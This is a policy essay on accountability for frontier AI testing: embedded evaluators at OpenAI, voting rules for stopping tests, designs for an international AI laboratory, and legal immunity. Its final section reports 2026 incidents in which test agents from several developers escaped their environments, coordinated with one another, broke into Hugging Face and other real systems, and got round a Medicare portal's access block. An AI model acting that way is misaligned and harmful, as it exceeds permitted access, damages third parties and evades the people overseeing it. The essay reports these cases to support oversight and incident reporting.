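Apollo's terms are the most fully documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

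This is less than employees have. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and they need to involve the company before substantive conversations with staff it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

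By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion.

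OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting critics when no law required it to, and Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is valuable. If Apollo reported that it could not reach a conclusion because it was not allowed to look, that would at least put pressure on the company. But OpenAI decides what evaluators may examine, whereas a drug company does not choose which deaths its data monitoring committee may count. The terms above cover what evaluators may see and publish, and they also give nobody outside OpenAI the power to stop a training run.

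### How many votes should it take to stop a test?

Suppose the seven members of the hypothetical consortium form a board, with one vote each, and agree that it can stop a test. They still have to decide how many votes that takes.

Assume that when a test is harmless, each member wrongly sees danger with probability 0.1, and that when a test is dangerous, each member misses the danger with probability 0.3. Assume also that they make these mistakes independently. If any one member can stop the test, a harmless test continues only if all seven judge it correctly:

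P(false stop) = 1 − 0.9^7 = 52%.

A dangerous test continues only if all seven miss the danger:

P(missed danger) = 0.3^7 = 0.02%.

For a rule that requires k votes, the general formulas are

P(false stop) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7−i), adding the terms from i = k to i = 7;

P(missed danger) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(7−i), adding the terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1.

Here C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of seven.

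| Votes needed to stop | Harmless tests stopped | Dangerous tests continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 7 (unanimity) | almost none | 92% |

A majority vote lets one in eight dangerous tests continue. A unanimity rule is useless for stopping work, though partners often prefer it because it offends nobody.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often tests are dangerous. If one test in 100 is dangerous, requiring one vote to stop instead of two reduces the expected harm only when a missed danger does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as a false stop. Two votes are better than three if the ratio is above about 490, and three are better than a majority if it is above about 23. These figures come from comparing the extra false stops in 99 harmless tests with the missed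 dangers avoided in one dangerous test. The members do not know the real probabilities, so they should not rely on the exact thresholds, but they should require fewer votes to stop when stopping does less harm.

### What if everyone reads the same report?

The calculation assumes that the members make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on the evaluator's summary. If the summary omits the login to the unfamiliar machine, all seven members can miss it.

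Suppose that in half of all cases every member simply follows the same report, which is wrong as often as a single member would be, and that in the other half they judge independently. If any one of them can stop a test, the chance of missing a danger becomes

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3^7 = 15%,

almost 700 times the earlier figure. Adding members would barely help, because the shared report alone accounts for nearly all of the 15%.

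The members should therefore look at different evidence where they can. The cloud host could check its network records, and the second university could check what the list of permitted systems was meant to include. They should also write down their first opinions before discussing them, so that the most confident person doesn't lead everyone into the same mistake. Shared interests can also lead members to the same mistake, since both developers may be slow to see a danger that would delay their product, even if they look at different logs.

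### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes another drawback of giving each member the power to stop a test. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts when their own estimate of its value is positive, the action happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody has badly overestimated the value, even if most of them judge correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish how they did it. If each can publish alone, the outcome depends on the scientist who is least worried about the risk.

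The curse explains why the one-vote rule stops 52% of harmless tests, since the most nervous member decides for the rest. It is much worse for actions that nobody can undo. If each of the seven members held a copy of a dangerous model and could publish it alone, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.7^7) that at least one would fail to see the danger. The figure is the same for unanimous stopping, because requiring everyone to agree to stop lets any one member continue. A consortium should therefore make it easy to stop a test and hard to release a model.

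Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement would suggest. They can talk to the others first, allow for the others' disagreement, or defer to the group. This is good advice when the members have similar information and time to talk. On the Friday evening in the example, they have neither. The others may be silent because they have not seen the logs, so their silence is not evidence that the engineer is wrong.

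### A short pause that one member can call

The members could let any one of them pause a test for a few hours, require two votes to extend the pause to three days, and require a majority for anything longer. This would resolve much of the dilemma by giving them options between carrying on and stopping for good.

The more a stop costs, the more votes it should need. Suppose missing a danger would cost €20 million. That is 20,000 times the cost of a pause that wastes €1,000 in idle machines, a ratio high enough to let one member decide. It is 500 times the cost of a three-day stop at €40,000, which narrowly favours requiring two votes over three. For a stop that costs €1 million, the ratio is only 20, and a majority is the better rule.

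The members need to use the pause to get better information. If they wait four hours and then vote with the same knowledge, a majority will still miss 12.6% of real dangers. But if they spend the time finding out who owns the machine, and this cuts each member's chance of missing a real danger from 30% to 10%, the majority's chance of missing it falls to 0.3%. Under these assumptions, roughly half of all harmless tests would still be interrupted briefly, but very few for long.

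Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for laboratories: a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal and a published record of every override. Requiring an outside body to extend the stop protects the laboratory against a supervisor who stops work too readily. In a consortium, the members could also forbid anyone to call a second pause on the same evidence, so that a nervous or hostile partner could not block a test with repeated short pauses.

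The software also has to be able to suspend the model without losing its state or the four days of results, which gives the developers much less reason to resist a pause. If the only available command destroys both, every pause does as much damage as a full stop, and the engineer will face pressure to wait until she is certain.

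## How would a joint international AI laboratory be held to account?

Several governments could avoid much of the seven members' confusion by funding one laboratory that employs its own researchers and runs its own machines. The engineer who saw the strange login would then have a single employer and a single chain of command. Accountability would instead be difficult at the top of that chain, because the governments that own the laboratory would also judge its conduct.

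Advocates usually call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of it and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. Some advocates want a laboratory that trains its own advanced models. Others, according to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, want one that only researches safety and gets access to companies' models. A laboratory that trains models is the harder case for accountability, because it could cause an accident itself.

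Suppose a joint laboratory is training a model that can run commands, and the model breaks into the computers of a hospital in a non-member country. Someone has to be able to stop the training run, someone outside the laboratory should be able to demand an explanation, and the hospital will want compensation.

### The Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI"

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describe a laboratory for Europe in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). The think tank estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, mostly for data centres. European states and close partners such as Canada would found the laboratory.

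A Member Representative Board of politicians, one from each country, would be in charge. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. The board would appoint the executive director, decide who may join, and approve any major decision to scale up or distribute a model. It would stay out of daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would prefer that influence to be open.

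Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. One of them, the Mission Alignment Board, would audit the laboratory's strategic decisions and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. It would also advise on which research programmes to start, and draft a plan for adding checks as AI becomes more capable. The politicians would have to approve this plan. At one point the blueprint also requires the executive director's approval, which would give the director a veto over new limits on the director's own power.

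The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to train larger models and how widely to share them. It could recommend that the laboratory publish a model openly, license it to vetted companies or keep it on the laboratory's own machines, but it could not make the decision. It would also help management write the safety rules, share responsibility for making sure staff follow them, and then audit whether they do. It would therefore be auditing its own work, so the Mission Alignment Board would be a better auditor.

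The executive director, who would have the final word on internal decisions, could stop a training run, but neither expert board could. The politicians could refuse to approve a larger run beforehand or dismiss the director afterwards, but they would receive reports only quarterly. If the hospital's computers came under attack on a Friday evening, the laboratory's response would depend on whether the director had already authorised someone on duty to act.

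The blueprint also provides for little questioning by outsiders. The Member Representative Board would have no formal external oversight, although citizens could hold their own country's representative to account. When the board voted by supermajority, each representative could blame the others, much as Thompson's officials do. The hospital's country would have no representative. If the laboratory released a model in the EU, the Commission would probably enforce the AI Act against it while helping to fund it and perhaps holding the tie-breaking vote on its board.

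Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create to do research with governments and companies. They prefer this legal form mainly because it is flexible and quick to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputing, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years. They list seven legal requirements for the laboratory, including freedom to pay competitive salaries and to earn money from its inventions, but they do not include compensation for outsiders.

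### A centralised American project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the United States could reduce the dangers if it brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task) into one project led by its government. The paper takes no position on whether it should. An international laboratory could borrow much of the design, which covers how to stop work in far more detail than the European blueprint does.

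Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at least every few months, and also whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. At the time of the proposal, company safety frameworks called for new tests after a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. Teams would also report any sign of an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for pausing, so that leaders would hear about a danger before they had to stop work.

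Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run by calling a designated person, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the teams found the threat credible, they would inform the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision.

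The President could also order a pause, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The order would go through the same designated person, because the data centre would have no outside connection for sending a shutdown command. Because that person would be a single point of failure, the project would need a deputy and regular drills.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse the power to pause. One alternative is to let staff request a pause but not order one, with the compliance or risk team quickly reviewing each request. She considers immediate authority more cautious because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within minutes or hours, and because requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage from sabotage.

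The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. It would mainly decide whether the project could train models at a new level of computing power and whether it could use a new model for particular kinds of internal research. She models its appointment partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The AI board would be much stronger than the safety board, which can demand a response from the Department of Energy but cannot make the department accept its advice.

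Staff would have to present a safety case before training starts, before the move to later training, before the model is used inside the project, and before any extension of its permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. Staff would also need one to resume training after a pause. The board could make minor, reversible decisions by simple majority, but it would need a supermajority to approve any of these stages or end a pause, so a paused model would stay paused if the board were divided. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

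Americans would have several ways to question the project. Congress could hold hearings, and a special inspector general could obtain records and investigate complaints from staff. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and these reports become public except for material that would endanger national security. People in other countries would have no comparable forum. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a "geopolitics division" to watch rival states and prepare for negotiations with them, but that would not give the foreign hospital anywhere to complain. None of her seven safety features covers compensation either.

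### A laboratory founded by treaty

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a closer copy of CERN. They attribute its success to six features:

- an international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability;
- no company, single country or outside body such as the Commission controls it, and all its money is public;
- each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing council;
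- its funding is large and can last for decades;
- its people and equipment are in one place;
- scientists come from all over Europe and later take what they have learned home.

A council of scientific and political delegates is better than a board of politicians because the scientists can tell when the laboratory's director has given an evasive answer, and the political delegates are still accountable to their governments. According to Chatham House, each CERN member has one vote and the council decides by simple majority, so a rich member could not dominate as easily as under the weighted voting in the European blueprint. Purely public funding would also prevent companies from using contributions to influence safety decisions.

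Keeping the machines on one site would make a run physically easier to stop, and the laboratory could enforce its own safety rules there, as CERN does. But the six features do not include a named person with the authority to stop a run, and a council of national delegates cannot assemble in minutes. The founders would have to add something like Hastings-Woodhouse's duty contact.

Hoos and Irgens want the laboratory to be free from control by the Commission or any one government. That independence would protect its research from politics, but it would also leave fewer outsiders who could demand answers from it. The council could question the director, but its members would have chosen the project, paid for it and staked some national prestige on it.

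### Why an injured outsider might not be able to sue

National courts usually cannot hear claims against an international organisation. States grant this immunity through the founding treaty, an agreement with the host country or their own laws. Without it, French judges could give CERN orders, and France would have more influence over CERN than the other members. Chatham House lists CERN's privileges and immunities among the things that insulate it from political pressure.

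The same immunity applies when an organisation hurts somebody. In 2010, United Nations peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. A treaty requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims against it, but the UN refused to consider the victims' claims. When the victims sued in the United States, an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even if it had not met that obligation.

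Immunity has limits. An organisation can waive it. In a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights held that judges should consider whether claimants have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. In 2019 the US Supreme Court decided that some organisations have only the narrower immunity of foreign governments, which generally does not cover commercial activity. Indian villagers won that ruling against the International Finance Corporation in a dispute over a power plant it had helped to finance, but they later lost the case because the conduct they complained of had mostly taken place outside the United States.

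The hospital would therefore depend on what the founders had written into the treaty. ITER's founding agreement is a partial model. It requires the organisation to compensate people for damage when the relevant law makes it liable, and requires members to consult one another if the cost exceeds the organisation's budget and insurance. But this does not waive the organisation's immunity, so a claimant could still have trouble enforcing the obligation. An AI laboratory's founders could do better by creating an independent claims tribunal, agreeing to be bound by its awards, and guaranteeing payment if the laboratory ran out of money.

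A Joint Undertaking would leave the hospital better off than a treaty without such terms. EU law generally requires these bodies to compensate for damage their staff cause at work, and an injured party can sue in the EU's own courts. The hospital would still have to prove that the laboratory had seriously breached a rule meant to protect parties like it, which is difficult when few rules on training AI exist. The American project could be worse for a foreign victim than either, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims over injuries suffered abroad and over many decisions that involve official discretion.

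| Design | Who can stop a training run | Who outside can question the decision | Who compensates the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Executive director; the expert boards only advise | Each country's citizens, through their own representative; nobody for non-members | The Joint Undertaking, if the hospital wins in the EU's courts |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical employee at first, then the board; also the President | Congress and an inspector general | Probably nobody, if the hospital is abroad |
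| Hoos and Irgens | Not specified; presumably the director or council | Member governments, through the council | Depends on the treaty |

### What has the EU built?

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced public money for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva," she said, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. When the Swiss, who host CERN, asked about their part in this, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic. In its action plan that April, the Commission said the gigafactories were inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN" (AIwire, 2025).

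Nobody has built a gigafactory yet. The Commission invited bids for up to seven in July 2026, closed the call on 12 November and expects to choose the winners by early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating. The plan relies on up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, put the amount committed at about €1 billion, which is also the maximum total of the EU's first-phase grants.

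The EU has also held a competition to build a large open model, won by a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. In October 2026 the EU launched RAISE, a scheme through which companies and foundations can pledge computing time, data and training to scientists. One result is a partnership between the French company Mistral and the particle physics laboratory CERN to build an AI model for physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

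Hoos and Irgens complained in early 2026 that the Commission was "playing with words". They described the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and its AI for Science programme as largely a bundle of research grants. By their criteria they were right, because neither initiative had a treaty, an independent council or a common site. A data centre also doesn't need the same governance as a laboratory, since its customers decide what to train.

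On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched something closer to a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states plan to form a consortium under EU law to pool computing time, and this consortium will own a non-profit company that hires researchers and chooses projects. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reported that the company should start work in 2027.

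EFAI's private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised about €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering a further 100 million hours of processor time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running constantly. The Commission wants each gigafactory to have around 100,000. EFAI is therefore a serious research project, but probably not a rival to the largest American developers.

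EFAI meets some of Hoos and Irgens's criteria better than the gigafactories do, because it will employ scientists and several states will own it. But it has no founding treaty and gets much of its money from industry. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), calls it a "landmark public-private venture".

The lack of a treaty helps an injured outsider, because an ordinary company has no immunity and the hospital could sue it. Winning might not help much if the company had few assets, because its shareholder, the states' consortium, would not normally have to pay its debts. An advisory committee will help choose EFAI's leaders, its first research priorities and the rules for sharing public computing time. The founders are still setting up the consortium and the company, so they could easily add insurance for damage to outsiders and a duty officer who can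 stop a run.

### Should a treaty come first?

Some critics think a joint laboratory is a distraction because governments lack enforcement more than research. Developers have already promised to define risks they would not accept, but no inspector can make them keep to the limits they chose, and a new laboratory would not change this. Unless its rivals paused, it would probably spend years catching up with them and add another competitor to the race. The critics want governments to agree first on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

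A joint laboratory could do much more for safety if it replaced the existing developers. One proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would make the laboratory the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. But this would require a treaty banning everyone else from developing it and a way to detect cheating. Competing companies would also have to merge, and the United States and China would have to trust the same laboratory.

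Chatham House has more practical doubts. A laboratory without the best models would depend on companies for information, and moving safety researchers there could take them away from where they can see risks develop. The laboratory might also be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. Chatham House still considers the idea a credible response to part of the problem, provided national regulation continues alongside it.

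The proponents answer that a law cannot require developers to use a safety method that nobody has invented. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that Europe cannot leave it to foreign companies or "bank on regulation alone". This is a good argument for publicly funded safety research, but a weaker one for training the most powerful models, since a laboratory could study many safety problems on smaller models.

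The history of nuclear inspection doesn't support a strict order either. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors much of their present work. A treaty on AI would also need verification methods that are not yet ready. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project to develop them, such as devices built into chips and ways to detect secret training runs from their energy use. She notes that this project would need less secrecy than the main one and could work with other countries.

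A joint laboratory could therefore begin with verification and safety research, and postpone training advanced models while governments negotiate a treaty. If they agreed on one, its inspectors could question the laboratory on behalf of countries that do not own it. If the talks failed, the founding states could still let outside inspectors in under the laboratory's own statutes. They would agree to this more easily before they had a valuable model to protect.

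## Who was responsible when AI tests involving several organisations went wrong in 2026?

The Friday evening in the seven-member example is invented, but in 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached real computers they had no permission to use. In some cases a developer and an outside evaluator were testing a model together. In others the developer was testing alone, and another organisation became involved only because an agent broke into its systems.

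*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three companies' cases using their own reports, press coverage and the account of one victim, Hugging Face. Much of this evidence comes from organisations involved in the events, so it is more reliable for establishing the order of events than for assigning blame.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Hugging Face had no part in the tests. Raftari reconstructs most of the following sequence from OpenAI's technical report:

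- In May, agents in separate test runs began leaving one another messages through shared internal software. By 26 May an OpenAI team had noticed the messages, and had also noticed agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents probing the network. Nobody stopped the test.
- The agents' activity later caused an outage. Staff removed the compromised software and cancelled the passwords and keys involved, and OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests.
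- On 9 July agents got out of their test environment. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion, a date that comes from OpenAI's report and Fortune's coverage of it.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. It connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI had known about the unauthorised internet access for at least 45 days before the intrusion began, and the monitoring alert came 13 days before it.

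OpenAI had a problem of many hands even though it was a single company. Raftari concludes that the people responsible for testing, research computers and corporate security each knew only part of what was happening and made local decisions without a shared account of it. The staff who dealt with the outage may well have thought they were fixing a software fault. Thompson would accept ignorance as an excuse only up to a point, and whoever approved the restart had good reason to ask what had caused the outage.

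In its defence, OpenAI explained that the models were running without the safeguards its products normally have. This was partly justified, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But it left the test environment as the main protection for other people's computers, so signs that agents were getting out of it were a strong reason to stop. OpenAI also said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

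In its report of 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators could not query the model, so this conclusion about motive is less certain than the evidence of scale.

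OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that its agents were involved, but by then Hugging Face had discovered the break-in itself.

### Anthropic and its outside test environment

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had both deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, but only Anthropic was using a test environment supplied by another organisation. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet.

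The models had conflicting evidence about whether they were acting on real systems. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model published a harmful software package where real programmers could download it. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, so the instructions did not make the harm inevitable.

Anthropic provided the models and had removed their safeguards. Either Anthropic or the supplier of the test environment could have checked for an internet connection before the tests began, and outsiders would need to know which of them had agreed to do so in order to assign responsibility. Anthropic did not treat the incidents as purely the supplier's mistake. It identified two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that lets it continue, and a willingness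 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal tests. In August it described new controls, including software that blocks suspicious commands, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI reported separate incidents that month in tests run by outside evaluators, again involving live internet access or configuration errors, so the weakness was not limited to one developer and one supplier.

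On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems in January. The first review missed this incident because it left out some sessions. Anthropic said it had notified the affected parties and asked METR to investigate independently.

The share of incidents that a review finds is roughly the share of runs it covers multiplied by the share of incidents it recognises in those runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company covers 95% of its runs and recognises 80% of the incidents in them. On average, it will find 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the incidents. If there are four incidents and it finds or misses each one independently, its chance of finding them all is only 0.76^4, or about 33%. This is why Raftari wants companies to prove that their reviews are complete. They could do this by planting a few known incidents among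 the records and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Google and Irregular

In May, an outside evaluator called Irregular tested the hacking abilities of Google's Gemini model in an environment that was supposed to be closed but was connected to the internet. Gemini gained access to the systems of three real organisations. As in one of Anthropic's cases, a fictional target shared its name with a real company.

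The public learned of this on 18 September from Reuters and The Guardian. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, confirmed it and said that Gemini had treated the websites as within the scope of its test. Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases and that the organisations had been told. Google had not announced it earlier because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

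A victim may prefer a private warning, and publicity can attract other attackers before the victim has repaired the weakness. But Google and Irregular both had an interest in concluding that no harm had occurred, and outsiders could not check whether it had. A public notice that did not name the three organisations could also have prompted other developers to look for the same fault in their own tests.

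Raftari, citing Irregular, dates a notification to late July but does not say who received it. If Irregular notified Google, the developer learned of the problem about two months or more after the test. If Irregular notified the victims, they waited that long for a warning about their own systems. Google has published no technical report, so this account relies on statements that Google and Irregular gave to journalists.

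### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case began with a search for information about public medical spending, not a hacking test. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent doing the search visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the information, but the agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, adds that the agent could write data to an internal server.

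OpenAI discovered the access in August, during a wider review of its models' behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics (*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*), the government did not receive formal notice until a week after that meeting. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident when they met.

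The notice arrived by email at a government agency's general address on 10 September, 84 days after the event. It took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre, then a minister, and finally Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report citing the BBC. Albanese announced the incident in New York in late September, telling reporters, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach*).

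The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese initially said the agent might have affected three other government sites, but Marles said the agent's visits to them appeared entirely normal.

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 29 September the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Altman acknowledged problems with the company's protocols. His explanation is plausible, since a company with a working procedure would presumably have known whom to call. The government was also at fault, because it had not detected the access and was slow to pass on the warning.

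### How long did each step take?

The table counts days from the event. Where only the month is public, it gives a range.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 9 days to first suspicion; 10 to the link with Hugging Face | Within 6 days, by its own discovery; date of OpenAI's direct notice unknown | 6 days (Hugging Face); 11 days (OpenAI) |
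| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Unknown | Unknown, but by 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Google and Irregular | May | Unknown | Unknown; possibly late July | 110–140 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | 44–74 days | 84 days | About 14 weeks |

OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia after it discovered the Medicare access. Știrile ProTV reports that the second delay was more than a month. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, while Australia did not know that anything had happened. Victims who are unaware of an incident depend most on a prompt warning, but cannot demand one.

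Raftari includes time in a formula for the risk of a test:

Risk = P(B | X) × I(B) × D.

Here B is an unauthorised crossing of the test's boundary, X is the way the test is set up, I is the expected impact, and D is the expected time before somebody contains the agent. If the probability of a crossing and its impact are the same, an agent that goes uncontained for ten days is ten times as risky as one contained in a day.

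This is a good reason to measure delays, but harm rarely grows so steadily. An agent may copy private files in its first hour, and ending the run on the second day does not retrieve them. Telling the victim still matters after containment, because another attacker could use the same weakness.

### Who could have prevented the delay?

| Case | Who set up the environment | Who could stop the run | Who told the victim |
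|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI; which employee is unknown | Hugging Face found out by itself; OpenAI later identified its agents as the source |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | An outside supplier | Anthropic could pause testing, as it later did; the supplier's power is unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Google and Irregular | Irregular ran the tests; who configured the network is unknown | Unknown; Google says Gemini stopped by itself | Unknown |
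| OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI, presumably | OpenAI, presumably | OpenAI, by email |

Most of the unknown entries concern tests that involved an outside evaluator or supplier. When OpenAI ran its own hacking tests, an investigator could at least start with OpenAI. In the joint tests, responsibility depends on unpublished contracts, which may leave the question open, as the unmodified DESCA agreement does.

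Google said that Gemini stopped, which is encouraging, but it did so only after gaining access. The next model might not stop, so a test still needs a person who can end it.

### What Australia proposes

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) give the review's formal subject as "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident".

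The government accepted all the recommendations but did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the most relevant ones from the government's list:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, among other things.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers and others who make them.
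- Recommendation 8 is to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

These are commitments to consider and explore. On the same day, however, the government went further by proposing to legally require frontier AI companies to notify it rapidly of incidents. It plans to include this duty in its AI Standards. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* set out the plan for those standards in July and promised a framework for large data centres and AI training. The government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung.

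Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined an "incident" or said how quickly a company must report one. When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the Medicare access within three days of discovering it, Australia would have heard between 4 August and 3 September, still 47 to 77 days after the event. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company some reason not to look for incidents. The law would work better if it required developers to search their records regularly and keep them long enough for others to check.

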